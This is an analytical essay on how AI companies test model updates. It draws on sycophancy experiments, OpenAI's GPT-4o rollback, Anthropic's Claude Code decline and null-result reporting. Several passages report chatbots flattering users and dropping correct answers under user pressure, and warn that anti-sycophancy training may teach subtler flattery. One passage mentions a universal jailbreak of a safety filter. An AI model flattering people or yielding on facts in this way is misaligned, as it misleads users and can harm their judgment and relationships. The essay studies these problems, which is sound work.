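The strongest evidence that people rate flattering answers highly comes from randomized experiments. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The chatbot had instructions to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

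Across the three experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher. In the live chat, those given sycophantic answers were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. They also considered themselves 25% more in the right about the conflict than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those given sycophantic answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

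These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot telling people they had behaved badly. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral version. They had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked to choose one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

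In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not significantly increase blame of the other person or reduce perspective-taking, compared with the neutral chatbot. The critical chatbot may therefore account for much of the effects on judgment that Cheng and colleagues found.

A longer test might not have exposed the problem, even though OpenAI's first statement blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In their largest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. Participants consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, and felt increasingly understood by it. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7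 compared with 5.70. A company that ran the same test and looked only at ratings of the chatbot would have seen nothing wrong.

Ratings can also fail to reflect a collapse in accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, four different system prompts. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, one asked for mild sycophancy, one asked for strong sycophancy, and a baseline gave no special instructions. They measured knowledge with MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, and in the TruthfulQA test a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed social issues, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions and rated it on five-point scales.

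| Version | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA after pressure | Respect, compared with accurate version | Satisfaction, compared with accurate version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants rated the accurate version as the least respectful and satisfying. The strongly sycophantic version kept only 8.7% of its correct answers under pressure, compared with the baseline's 59.6%, yet their ratings did not differ significantly. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a rating difference of less than a third of a point. Scores on MMLU-Pro, an ordinary knowledge benchmark, also hardly changed, because the test includes no user objections. A model that abandons correct answers when a user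 objects could therefore still score well on offline evaluations of this kind.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so participants did not knowingly choose wrong answers. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to improve emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

Users' ratings of Claude show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false or to let the model make their moral judgments and personal decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average for some types of conversation in which users appeared to have acted on the result, perhaps because they had begun to regret it. People may also rate personal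 conversations differently from technical ones, so the risk itself may not explain the higher ratings. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, so these conversations would barely change the overall share of thumbs-up.

Other evidence suggests that people dislike obvious flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged answers about personal and workplace conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose from critical to neutral or mildly affirming answers, then fell at the two most sycophantic levels. If this holds more widely, users can rate gross flattery lower but still rate a small shift towards agreement higher. Naveed and Fain found no such fall for their strongly sycophantic version, so the point at which people object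 probably depends on the task.

### Tone and length

To test whether a friendly tone explains why people prefer sycophantic answers, Cheng and colleagues presented the same advice in a warm, informal style and in a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on participants' ratings of quality or on their wish to return, while agreement raised both. At Meta, however, the most visible change in the versions that received more hearts was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. The two results are compatible, because users often send a heart to end a conversation warmly, which is different from judging the quality of advice.

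A company can check whether length affects side-by-side votes by separately counting the votes on pairs of similar length. Suppose a new version wins 54% of all votes but only 49% when the two answers are about equally long. Its advantage then comes from the pairs in which the lengths differ. Those votes may still be right, because a longer answer may contain something useful that the shorter one left out. Graders would have to check whether the extra text helps.

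### The case for asking users

User ratings cover requests that no benchmark contains. Han and colleagues argue that expert raters, who follow written guidelines, may not share the priorities of the people who use a chatbot. Among new users of Meta AI, they found that each rise of 10 percentage points in the first day's thumbs-up ratio went with 5% higher odds of still being active in the second week, and the same rise in the thumbs-down ratio went with 7% lower odds. This doesn't show that better answers made people stay, since someone who already likes the product may both rate it well and return.

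Even after the withdrawal, OpenAI called the thumbs signal "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped the company notice the problem during the weekend after the launch. Lambert raises the possibility that the update was a better assistant for most requests and failed only at personal reflection and debate. In that case, the average rating may have accurately reflected the quality of most answers but not the serious harm in a few. OpenAI says it had not made personal advice a primary focus, although people had begun to use ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier.

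### How much weight to give a tester's doubts

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and notes that researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. With so many measurements, they can easily forget that something important may be missing.

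Testers' impressions can be wrong too, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 good ones. Then 8 of their 26 warnings, or 31%, are justified. That rate is too low to justify cancelling every update that makes testers uneasy, but high enough to justify delaying the launch while staff find out why.

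A favourable A/B test result should not have reassured OpenAI about sycophancy. If a sycophantic update is as likely as a good one to please users, a favourable result leaves the probability of a fault at 31%. If a sycophantic update is more likely to please them, the result raises that probability. The testers' remarks about tone could have led OpenAI to compare how the two versions responded to people with bad plans or false beliefs. No metric in the A/B test measured those responses in enough detail.

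### What OpenAI has reported since

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and announce even subtle updates. It said it would release some updates to volunteers first. In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback.

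Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company had graded answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also graded a random sample of live answers and found sycophancy 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. The April test lacked this kind of direct measurement. But for the live answers, OpenAI published only the relative falls, without a sample size or confidence interval. A 69% fall could be from 10% of answers to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%.

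The sycophancy score is itself a proxy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that less blatant flattery is a large improvement for now, but warns that training against it may teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice. If OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, its figures could not reveal flattery the grader misses.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts on conversations with people in distress, and that an October update reduced answers that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance, built around cases that its models handled badly, and notes that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model produced forbidden content on a sample resembling real traffic. It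 could estimate the missing absolute rate for sycophancy the same way.

Later models are still sycophantic. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions agreed with the user's stated opinion 72–80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When users said they really liked a piece of work, its feedback became more positive in 95% of comparisons, excluding ties.

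## Claude Code's decline in March and April 2026

In OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, users' reactions favoured the worse version. A year later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, correctly complained of a decline that the company's own tests had largely missed. The tool lets a Claude model read and edit a user's files and run commands over many steps. On 23 April 2026, after weeks of complaints, Anthropic blamed three changes to the software and settings around the model. Anthropic had knowingly accepted a small loss of quality from one change, but the harm from the other two was unintended.

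### Three changes in seven weeks

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives these dates:

| Change | In effect | Days | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Caching fault | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

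The changes also affected two related products, but not the API.

Anthropic deliberately made medium effort the default and told users in a dialog. Effort affects how long the model thinks, how many files it reads and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, though the company published no figures for either. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, called the setting a "sweet spot" for most users.

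Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and after more complaints the company restored the higher default. Internal evaluations had caught this problem, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* lists it among those they missed. Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind, perhaps because a small average loss can fall mostly on people who use the tool for hard tasks.

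The higher default may not have returned for everyone on 7 April. VentureBeat reports that the changelog entry for that day lists business customers and people who pay by usage, but not individual subscribers.

The caching fault came from a change meant to save time and computing costs. Claude Code sends the whole conversation with every request, including the model's earlier reasoning, and the server caches it to avoid processing it again. The cache expires after a long break. In an extreme case that Cherny described, according to InfoQ, a user returning to a conversation of 900,000 tokens would use up a significant part of their allowance with one message. Anthropic therefore meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. For example, Claude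 might leave an odd-looking function alone because another program needed it, then delete it two turns later because that reason was no longer in the conversation.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic attributes this to the same fault, which stopped the server from reusing its cached copy. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

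Anthropic introduced the length limit with Opus 4.7, a wordy model. It told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic then removed the limit.

### What the tests could not have shown

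A benchmark task usually starts a new session and runs to the end without a break, so adding more tasks of this kind won't reveal a fault that begins after an hour of inactivity. Research on coding benchmarks has a similar gap. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested only agent programs that keep the full conversation history and left those that shorten it for future work.

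Anthropic called resumed sessions a "corner case", but they are normal for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) writes that he had 11 open sessions he had left for an hour or more, and that he probably spends more time in such sessions than in new ones. One developer's habits don't show how common this is, but Anthropic could measure it from its own records and then test new and resumed sessions in proportion to their use.

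OpenAI found a related problem in Codex, its competing coding tool. When a Codex conversation gets too long, the model summarises it and continues from the summary. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that performance in evaluations fell with each summary in a session, and that a growing share of sessions used summaries. Quality could therefore fall for the average user as people took on longer jobs, even if OpenAI changed nothing, and a benchmark of short tasks would not have detected the drop.

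Many of Anthropic's employees used a build of Claude Code for testing new features instead of the public build, so their daily use was weaker evidence about the public version than it seemed. Engineers missed the caching fault even when they tested public builds, because a separate change to how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. An internal experiment with message queues also made the fault harder to reproduce.

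Products like these have many switches that turn a feature on for some users and off for others. During its investigation, the Codex team removed over 60 of them and planned to remove 80 more. Sixty independent switches have about a billion billion possible combinations, which is too many to test, but a company can test the most common ones and record which combination a user had when something went wrong.

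The timing of Anthropic's changes made the decline harder to recognise. From 26 March to 7 April, the lower effort and the caching fault were both active, but the caching fault affected only people who resumed old sessions. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three changes was active in the latest version. Then the length limit made coding worse again, this time on the newest model as well. Averaging all complaints over these weeks would have shown a vague decline with changing symptoms, but counting only reports of forgetfulness from resumed sessions might have shown a sharp rise after 26 March.

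### The 3% drop

Anthropic found the harm from the length limit by removing individual lines from the system prompt and running a broad set of evaluations, a method called ablation. On one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the length limit. Anthropic doesn't give an error bar, the number of evaluations or the number of runs. It also doesn't say whether the drop was 3 percentage points or 3% of the score.

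The drop is hard to interpret without an error bar, because the scores of coding agents vary a lot between identical runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, agent program and temperature setting ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

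A tiny difference early in a task can decide whether the agent succeeds. In one example, two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later inserted code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem.

*WatchPoint* (2026) gives another measure of this noise. It reports two runs of a coding model with the same settings, in which a simulated user could step in only after the first attempt had failed. The first attempts should have had the same results in both runs, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one and failed in the other. When Amazon's researchers reran a small Llama model on ordinary benchmark questions, only 1.3% of answers flipped.

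Suppose that Anthropic's evaluations were as noisy as a typical combination in the Bjarnason study, that the 3% means percentage points, and that the company ran each version of the prompt once. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points, so a harmless line would appear to lower the score by at least 3 points about 8% of the time. The chance of at least one such drop increases with the number of evaluations:

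| Evaluations | Chance of at least one drop of 3 points or more |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 20 | 81% |

Tests that combine several benchmarks, like those used for quantized models, correct for this.

Chance is a less likely explanation because both models dropped on the same evaluation. On a single evaluation, a harmless line would appear to lower both scores by at least 3 points only 0.6% of the time. But if engineers tested 20 lines on ten evaluations each, making 200 comparisons per model, we'd expect about one such double drop by chance. If they also ran each version four times, the probability of even one double drop would be at most about 1 in 900. Anthropic may well have run each version that many times, and publishing the number of runs would settle the question.

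Even if the loss is real, 3% probably exaggerates it, because the engineers chose this evaluation after seeing that it had dropped. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns about the reverse problem, in which a team looks at its results and reports the best run. Repeating the evaluation with and without the line, and counting only the new runs, would correct for this.

Anthropic was still right to remove the line straight away, because it could do so in minutes and the drawback was somewhat longer text. The harm also had a plausible explanation, since the company says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems.

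The evaluations before the release found no loss, but noise could have hidden one. With the same assumed noise and one run per version, an evaluation would detect a true 3-point loss only 29% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about four runs of each version. For a one-point loss, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it would take 36. More runs would not have helped, though, if the earlier evaluations included none of the work that the length limit harmed. Anthropic doesn't describe the earlier or later evaluations, so outsiders can't tell whether the first ones were too noisy or too narrow.

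### Complaints as evidence

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. To make that distinction, a company has to know how much the number of complaints normally varies.

Suppose a coding tool has a million sessions a week. In the eight weeks before a change, it gets 36, 44, 39, 52, 41, 33, 47 and 28 complaints per 100,000 sessions. The average is 40 per 100,000, or 400 complaints a week. If complaints arrived independently, the standard deviation would be √400 = 20 complaints, or 2 per 100,000. The actual standard deviation is 7.7 per 100,000, nearly four times as large, because outages, news stories and popular posts make many people complain at once.

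In the first week after the change, the rate is 52. This is six standard deviations above average if complaints are independent, but only about one and a half given the variation actually observed, and one earlier week had a rate just as high. If the rates in the next three weeks are 58, 49 and 57, the four-week average is 54, about three standard errors above the old average, which is hard to explain by chance. By then the change has been in place for a month, and the rise could still have another cause.

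A randomized comparison would be much faster. If half of the users get the change and the other half don't, a news story affects both groups about equally. With the same rates of 40 and 52, the two groups would send about 200 and 260 complaints in the first week, a difference of 2.8 standard errors (assuming complaints are otherwise independent).

Other events would have distorted a simple before-and-after comparison. VentureBeat reports that on 26 March, the day the caching fault went live, Anthropic also tightened its usage limits for busy hours. It expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would not have reached before. A rise in complaints about limits that week could have come from the new policy, the fault or both.

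The timing of public complaints can also be misleading. Some of the most widely shared posts appeared on 11 and 12 April, after Anthropic fixed the caching fault and before it added the length limit. The people who wrote them may have been describing earlier problems, or may not yet have installed the fixed version. One poster wrote that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on a benchmark that tests whether models make up answers, and called this proof of a downgrade. The first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that on the six tasks in both tests, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

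Other measurements from outside the company are also hard to use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality, but gives no sample size. She also cites tests by another security firm, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Veracode's tests compare two models, so they can't show what happened to Claude Code between March and April. An independent tracker running 50 tasks a day also could not have reliably detected a 3-point loss lasting four days.

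The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, who analysed 6,852 session files. She found that Claude had begun to reason less and to edit code before researching it, and she dated the decline to February. Cherny replied that Claude Code had begun to hide the model's reasoning from stored transcripts, which probably distorted her analysis. But he also said that in February the company had started letting the model decide how long to think.

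Five reports from another user suggest that this setting sometimes did harm. The reports included feedback IDs, which let staff look up the sessions. Cherny wrote that all the requests had used high effort, so the lower default could not be the cause. On the turns where the model had invented facts, it had not reasoned at all. Anthropic's account of 23 April doesn't mention this problem, so its three causes may not explain every complaint. Staff could rule out the lower default because the reports identified specific sessions, which general posts calling Claude "dumber" don't do.

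Users also noticed faults in August and September 2025 before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* describes a routing error, a server misconfiguration and a compiler bug. The routing error was at its worst on 31 August. The misconfiguration corrupted some answers from Opus 4 and 4.1 on 25–28 August and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September, and the compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic identified the faults only after many users reported problems. It promised more sensitive tests and continuous monitoring. The 2026 faults arose in Claude Code's own software and settings, so better tests of the model servers alone would not have caught them.

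Users also complain when a company has changed little or nothing. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that in late 2023 users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and that OpenAI denied making significant changes. Such a denial is weak evidence, since Anthropic also played down the 2026 problem at first. Engineers who investigated complaints about Codex in October 2025 found no single large fault, but they did find several small ones. One bug, which made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence, affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team had extended its feedback tool to record which hardware had handled a conversation. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slightly worse performance on some older machines and removed them.

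### Ablations, soak periods and gradual rollouts

Anthropic promised several changes to its process, and most of them address a particular blind spot.

| Promise | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| More staff use the exact public build | Faults that internal versions don't have |
| Broad evaluations of each system prompt change, on every model | Losses outside a narrow set of tests, or on one model only |
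| Ablation of individual prompt lines | One harmful line hidden among many |
| Soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before wider release | Faults that take time to appear |
| Gradual rollouts | Overlapping changes that look like one vague decline |
| Automated code review with access to more repositories | Bugs that involve several systems |

Some evidence supports the last promise. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the relevant repositories and asked it to review the faulty caching change, it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew was there.

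Removing one line at a time can miss harm that either of two lines is enough to cause. Suppose that one line tells the model to keep its text under 25 words and another tells it to be as brief as possible, and that either is enough to make it skip useful planning. Removing only one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both look harmless. Engineers therefore have to remove related lines together as well. Even without these combinations, testing 20 lines on two models takes 80,000 attempts if each line is tested on each model with four runs of a 500-task benchmark.

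A gradual rollout helps most if the company assigns users at random and compares those who have the change with those who don't yet have it. If several rollouts overlap, assigning users to each one independently lets the company separate their effects. Differences take longer to detect in a small rollout. In the example with 40 and 52 complaints per 100,000 sessions, giving the change to 10% of users would produce a difference of only 1.6 standard errors in the first week, and reaching 2.8 would take three weeks.

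Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that "could trade off against intelligence". The lower default effort clearly fit that description, but the caching change might not have, because its designers expected it only to save time and computing costs. To catch this kind of fault, a company has to apply the same precautions to changes it believes are harmless.

None of the promises includes a test that resumes an old session. Such a test wouldn't require an hour's wait, because software can complete half of a benchmark task, set the time of the last message back by an hour, and then continue. Running the same tasks with and without the simulated break would show whether resuming a session makes the model perform worse.

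## Why labs report finding no effect, and what such a report must contain

In five of the seven cases, the company that changed the model also ran the test. The table lists one test from each case. The smallest loss is the minimum detectable effect at 80% power. If a company left out a number needed for the calculation, the cell includes an assumption.

| Intervention | Metric | Sample | Reported result | Smallest loss the test would usually find | Who ran it |
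| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark in Gemini | Thumbs-up share | About 20 million responses, number of ratings unpublished | No significant difference | 0.6 points, if users rated 1% of responses | Google |
| Safety filter on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Refusal rate | 5,000 conversations | Rise of 0.38 points, "not statistically significant" | Rise of 0.8 points, if the model already refused 2% and the samples count as separate | Anthropic |
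| 8-bit cache in Llama 3.1 8B | Right and wrong answers, question by question | 25,282 questions | Significant drop of 0.79 points | 0.5 points | Researchers at Amazon |
| Unannounced changes by hosts of Llama models | Distance between two sets of answers | 250 answers per version | 11 of 31 endpoints differed | Not applicable, since the test detects any change | Outside researchers, one of whom co-founded a tested host |
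| Steering of Claude 3 Sonnet | Accuracy on MMLU | Ten answers per question | No significant loss at moderate strengths | Unpublished | Anthropic |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices, usage | A small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Not applicable, since flattery pleased users | OpenAI |
| Length limit in Claude Code | Internal evaluations | Unpublished | No regressions, then a 3% drop on a broader set | 6 points, for 500 tasks run once per version | Anthropic |

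All five developers' tests favoured the change, at least at first, and both outside tests found differences. But seven cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not a random sample. The outside teams also had more chances to find a difference, since they tested 12 quantized versions and 31 endpoints. Outside researchers have their own incentive to find differences, because journals prefer significant results, and a team that found none might never have published.

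The tests also measured different things. Amazon compared answers one by one, so about 25,000 questions were enough to find a drop of half a point. Google had almost 800 times as many responses, but learned only whether the users who rated them were pleased.

No developer published a margin for the metric in the table. Anthropic came closest, with a limit of 0.5 points on extra refusals, but that limit applied to WildChat, a different set of conversations.

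### The argument from incentives

Published null results can mislead even when no one is dishonest. The developer chooses the metric, the sample and whether to publish. A small test costs less than a large one and is more likely to find no effect, which helps the people who want the intervention accepted. If all of this is true, the public will see many weak null results and few reports of small losses.

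Developers control most of the evidence from live tests, because only they can assign users to versions and only they hold the ratings. Anyone can run a benchmark on a public model, but few results get a second check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party, not always the developer, had reported a score. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. When a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings needed to reproduce it, and the developers gave none.

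Outsiders can still criticise the choice of metric. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* objects that a thumbs-up from someone who asked a chatbot a question is a poor measure of writing. In one of Google's side-by-side examples, one answer had "respiratory failure" where the other had "cessation of breathing". A patient in respiratory failure may still be breathing, but few users would click thumbs-down over the difference. This is a fair criticism of the metric but weak evidence against the watermark, because an unwatermarked model also picks between such phrases at random. The article accepts that watermarked text may be little worse than other AI text.

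How much money a small test saves depends on the method. Human graders and long coding tasks are expensive, so using fewer of them saves a team a meaningful amount. Testing on live traffic costs a large company almost nothing extra, and Google's test was not small.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every company reports honestly. Suppose that ten companies add the same watermark, that it lowers the thumbs-up share by 0.5 points, and that each company tests it with 33,600 ratings per arm. About three will find a significant loss and seven will not. If the three drop the watermark without comment and the seven publish, readers will see only seven null results. Readers could correct much of this distortion if the seven reports included their estimates. Those estimates would show an average loss of about 0.33 points, which is about 2.5 standard errors from zero when the results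 are pooled.

A null result helps a company that wants users to accept a change. Anthropic adopted its watermark to comply with European law but applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. Customers outside Europe therefore get the watermark without a legal reason for it, and want to hear that it doesn't reduce quality.

The claims about this watermark also became stronger each time they were repeated. Dathathri and colleagues first report that the differences in ratings were statistically insignificant, then call the difference in quality "negligible", and then conclude that there is no loss. Anthropic describes Google's ratings correctly in its announcement, but promises no practical impact in the summary. On its help page, Anthropic tells users that the watermark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability of Claude's response". The ratings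 alone do not justify this confidence, although the mathematics of the method justifies some of it.

### Why a lab might look for harm

A company also has good reason to find out whether a change makes its product worse, because customers can move to a competitor. Safety filters use computing power and block paying users, so staff responsible for sales or hardware have a strong reason to show that a filter is expensive.

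Labs do publish unfavorable results. The post that called the rise in refusals insignificant also reported that the filter used 23.7% more computing power. Sharma and colleagues then invited the public to attack the improved filter for a week. Anthropic added to the same post that one participant had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The company also published its finding that steering caused age bias in Claude 3 Sonnet.

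But customers can punish only a loss they notice, and few will notice a fall of a few tenths of a point. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and Anthropic's account of Claude Code came after public complaints, so they are weaker evidence that labs volunteer bad news.

A company can badly want to know about a small loss of quality but gain little by announcing it. Incentives are therefore a better reason to doubt a company's public reports than its internal decisions. But they can also affect internal monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers, lists organizational incentives and culture among the obstacles.

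### Carelessness, bias and intent

Carelessness can produce errors in either direction, whereas bias produces more errors that favor the company. The seven cases contain errors in both directions. Anthropic's error bars made the rise in refusals look less certain than it was, but its 3% figure probably overstated the harm from the length limit in Claude Code.

When a test looks for harm, reading "not significant" as "no effect" always favours the intervention. Doctors and academic researchers make this mistake too, so a lab may make it because its staff were taught statistics the same way.

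Incentives can also affect what careful, honest people choose to check. If a test shows that a safety filter ruins many answers, the team that built the filter will look for a bug in the test, but if the test shows no harm, they may publish the result without looking for one. Published results can therefore be too favourable even if no one intends to mislead.

Companies in other industries have deliberately misled the public. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Researchers established that deception with evidence of what the companies knew. The seven AI cases contain no comparable evidence, so they do not show intent.

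### What commercial A/B tests reveal

Companies test their websites far more often than labs publish tests of their models, so researchers have used website tests to study how people behave when a result matters to them. In *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) followed 2,101 commercial experiments daily. They compared tests just below 90% confidence with tests just above it, to see whether crossing that line made people stop. They estimated that 57% of experimenters whose results came near the line stopped because the result had crossed it, and that this raised the share of false discoveries among such experiments from 33% to 42%. A revised abstract, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, gives 73% of experimenters and a rise from 33% to 40%.

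A later study, *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* (Miller and Hosanagar, 2025), found almost no such behaviour in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms. Miller and Hosanagar looked for signs of manipulation around the usual significance thresholds, and ran simulations to confirm that their methods would have detected a modest amount. Their null result is therefore more informative than most of those in the table.

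The disagreement may come from differences in the data. The earlier experiments ran in 2014, before the testing platform introduced p-values that stay valid under continuous checking. Berman and colleagues also saw when each experimenter stopped, whereas Miller and Hosanagar analysed the p-values. A shop that launches a useless feature mostly misleads itself, and Miller and Hosanagar suggest that firms learn from experience and have money at stake.

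Berman and colleagues offer two explanations for early stopping. Many people have poor statistical skills, and some gain from a particular result, such as an advertising agency that tests its own campaign for a client. A lab that reports publicly on its own safety filter is like the agency in that other people will rely on the result. But both studies concern people who hoped to find an effect, so the studies are only indirect evidence about labs that hope to find none.

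*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) lists ways in which an analyst can favour a launch, such as stopping on the first good day, choosing metrics or user groups afterwards, and switching between statistical methods. An analyst who hopes to find no difference has similar options, and can pick the metric on which the versions were closest. If a company has five independent metrics, each with a 50% chance of detecting a real loss, there is a 97% chance that at least one will miss it.

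### Margins in medicine

Drug companies also test their own products and profit from the results, but medicine has rules that limit their choices. Authors who follow CONSORT (2025), a checklist for reporting randomized trials, state whether a trial aimed to show superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority. They also describe changes to the plan, the funder's role, and where others can get the anonymised data and statistical code. ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* lists a separate extension for non-inferiority and equivalence trials, under which authors state and justify the margin.

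The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance explains how to choose a margin. It starts with how much better the standard drug was than a placebo in earlier trials. The margin has to be smaller than that benefit, because a new drug that lost all of it could be useless. Researchers then use medical judgment to decide how much of the benefit patients could reasonably give up. In trials of heart drugs, this is often half.

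Because chatbots have no placebo, a company could instead compare its margin with the gain from its last upgrade. If the upgrade raised the thumbs-up share by 2 percentage points, a margin of 0.5 points would allow an intervention to undo at most a quarter of that gain. Readers would find it easier to debate whether a quarter of the gain is too much to lose than whether half a point is.

Drug regulators also worry that a badly run trial can make two treatments look equally good. If half of the patients in each group stop taking their pills, the difference between the groups shrinks. A watermark test has the same weakness if a software error leaves some of the "watermarked" answers unmarked, or if the ratings barely change with quality. A company can check the ratings by sending a small third group of requests to a slightly older model that it knows is worse. If the ratings for that group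 don't fall either, they are a poor way to detect a loss of quality.

### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

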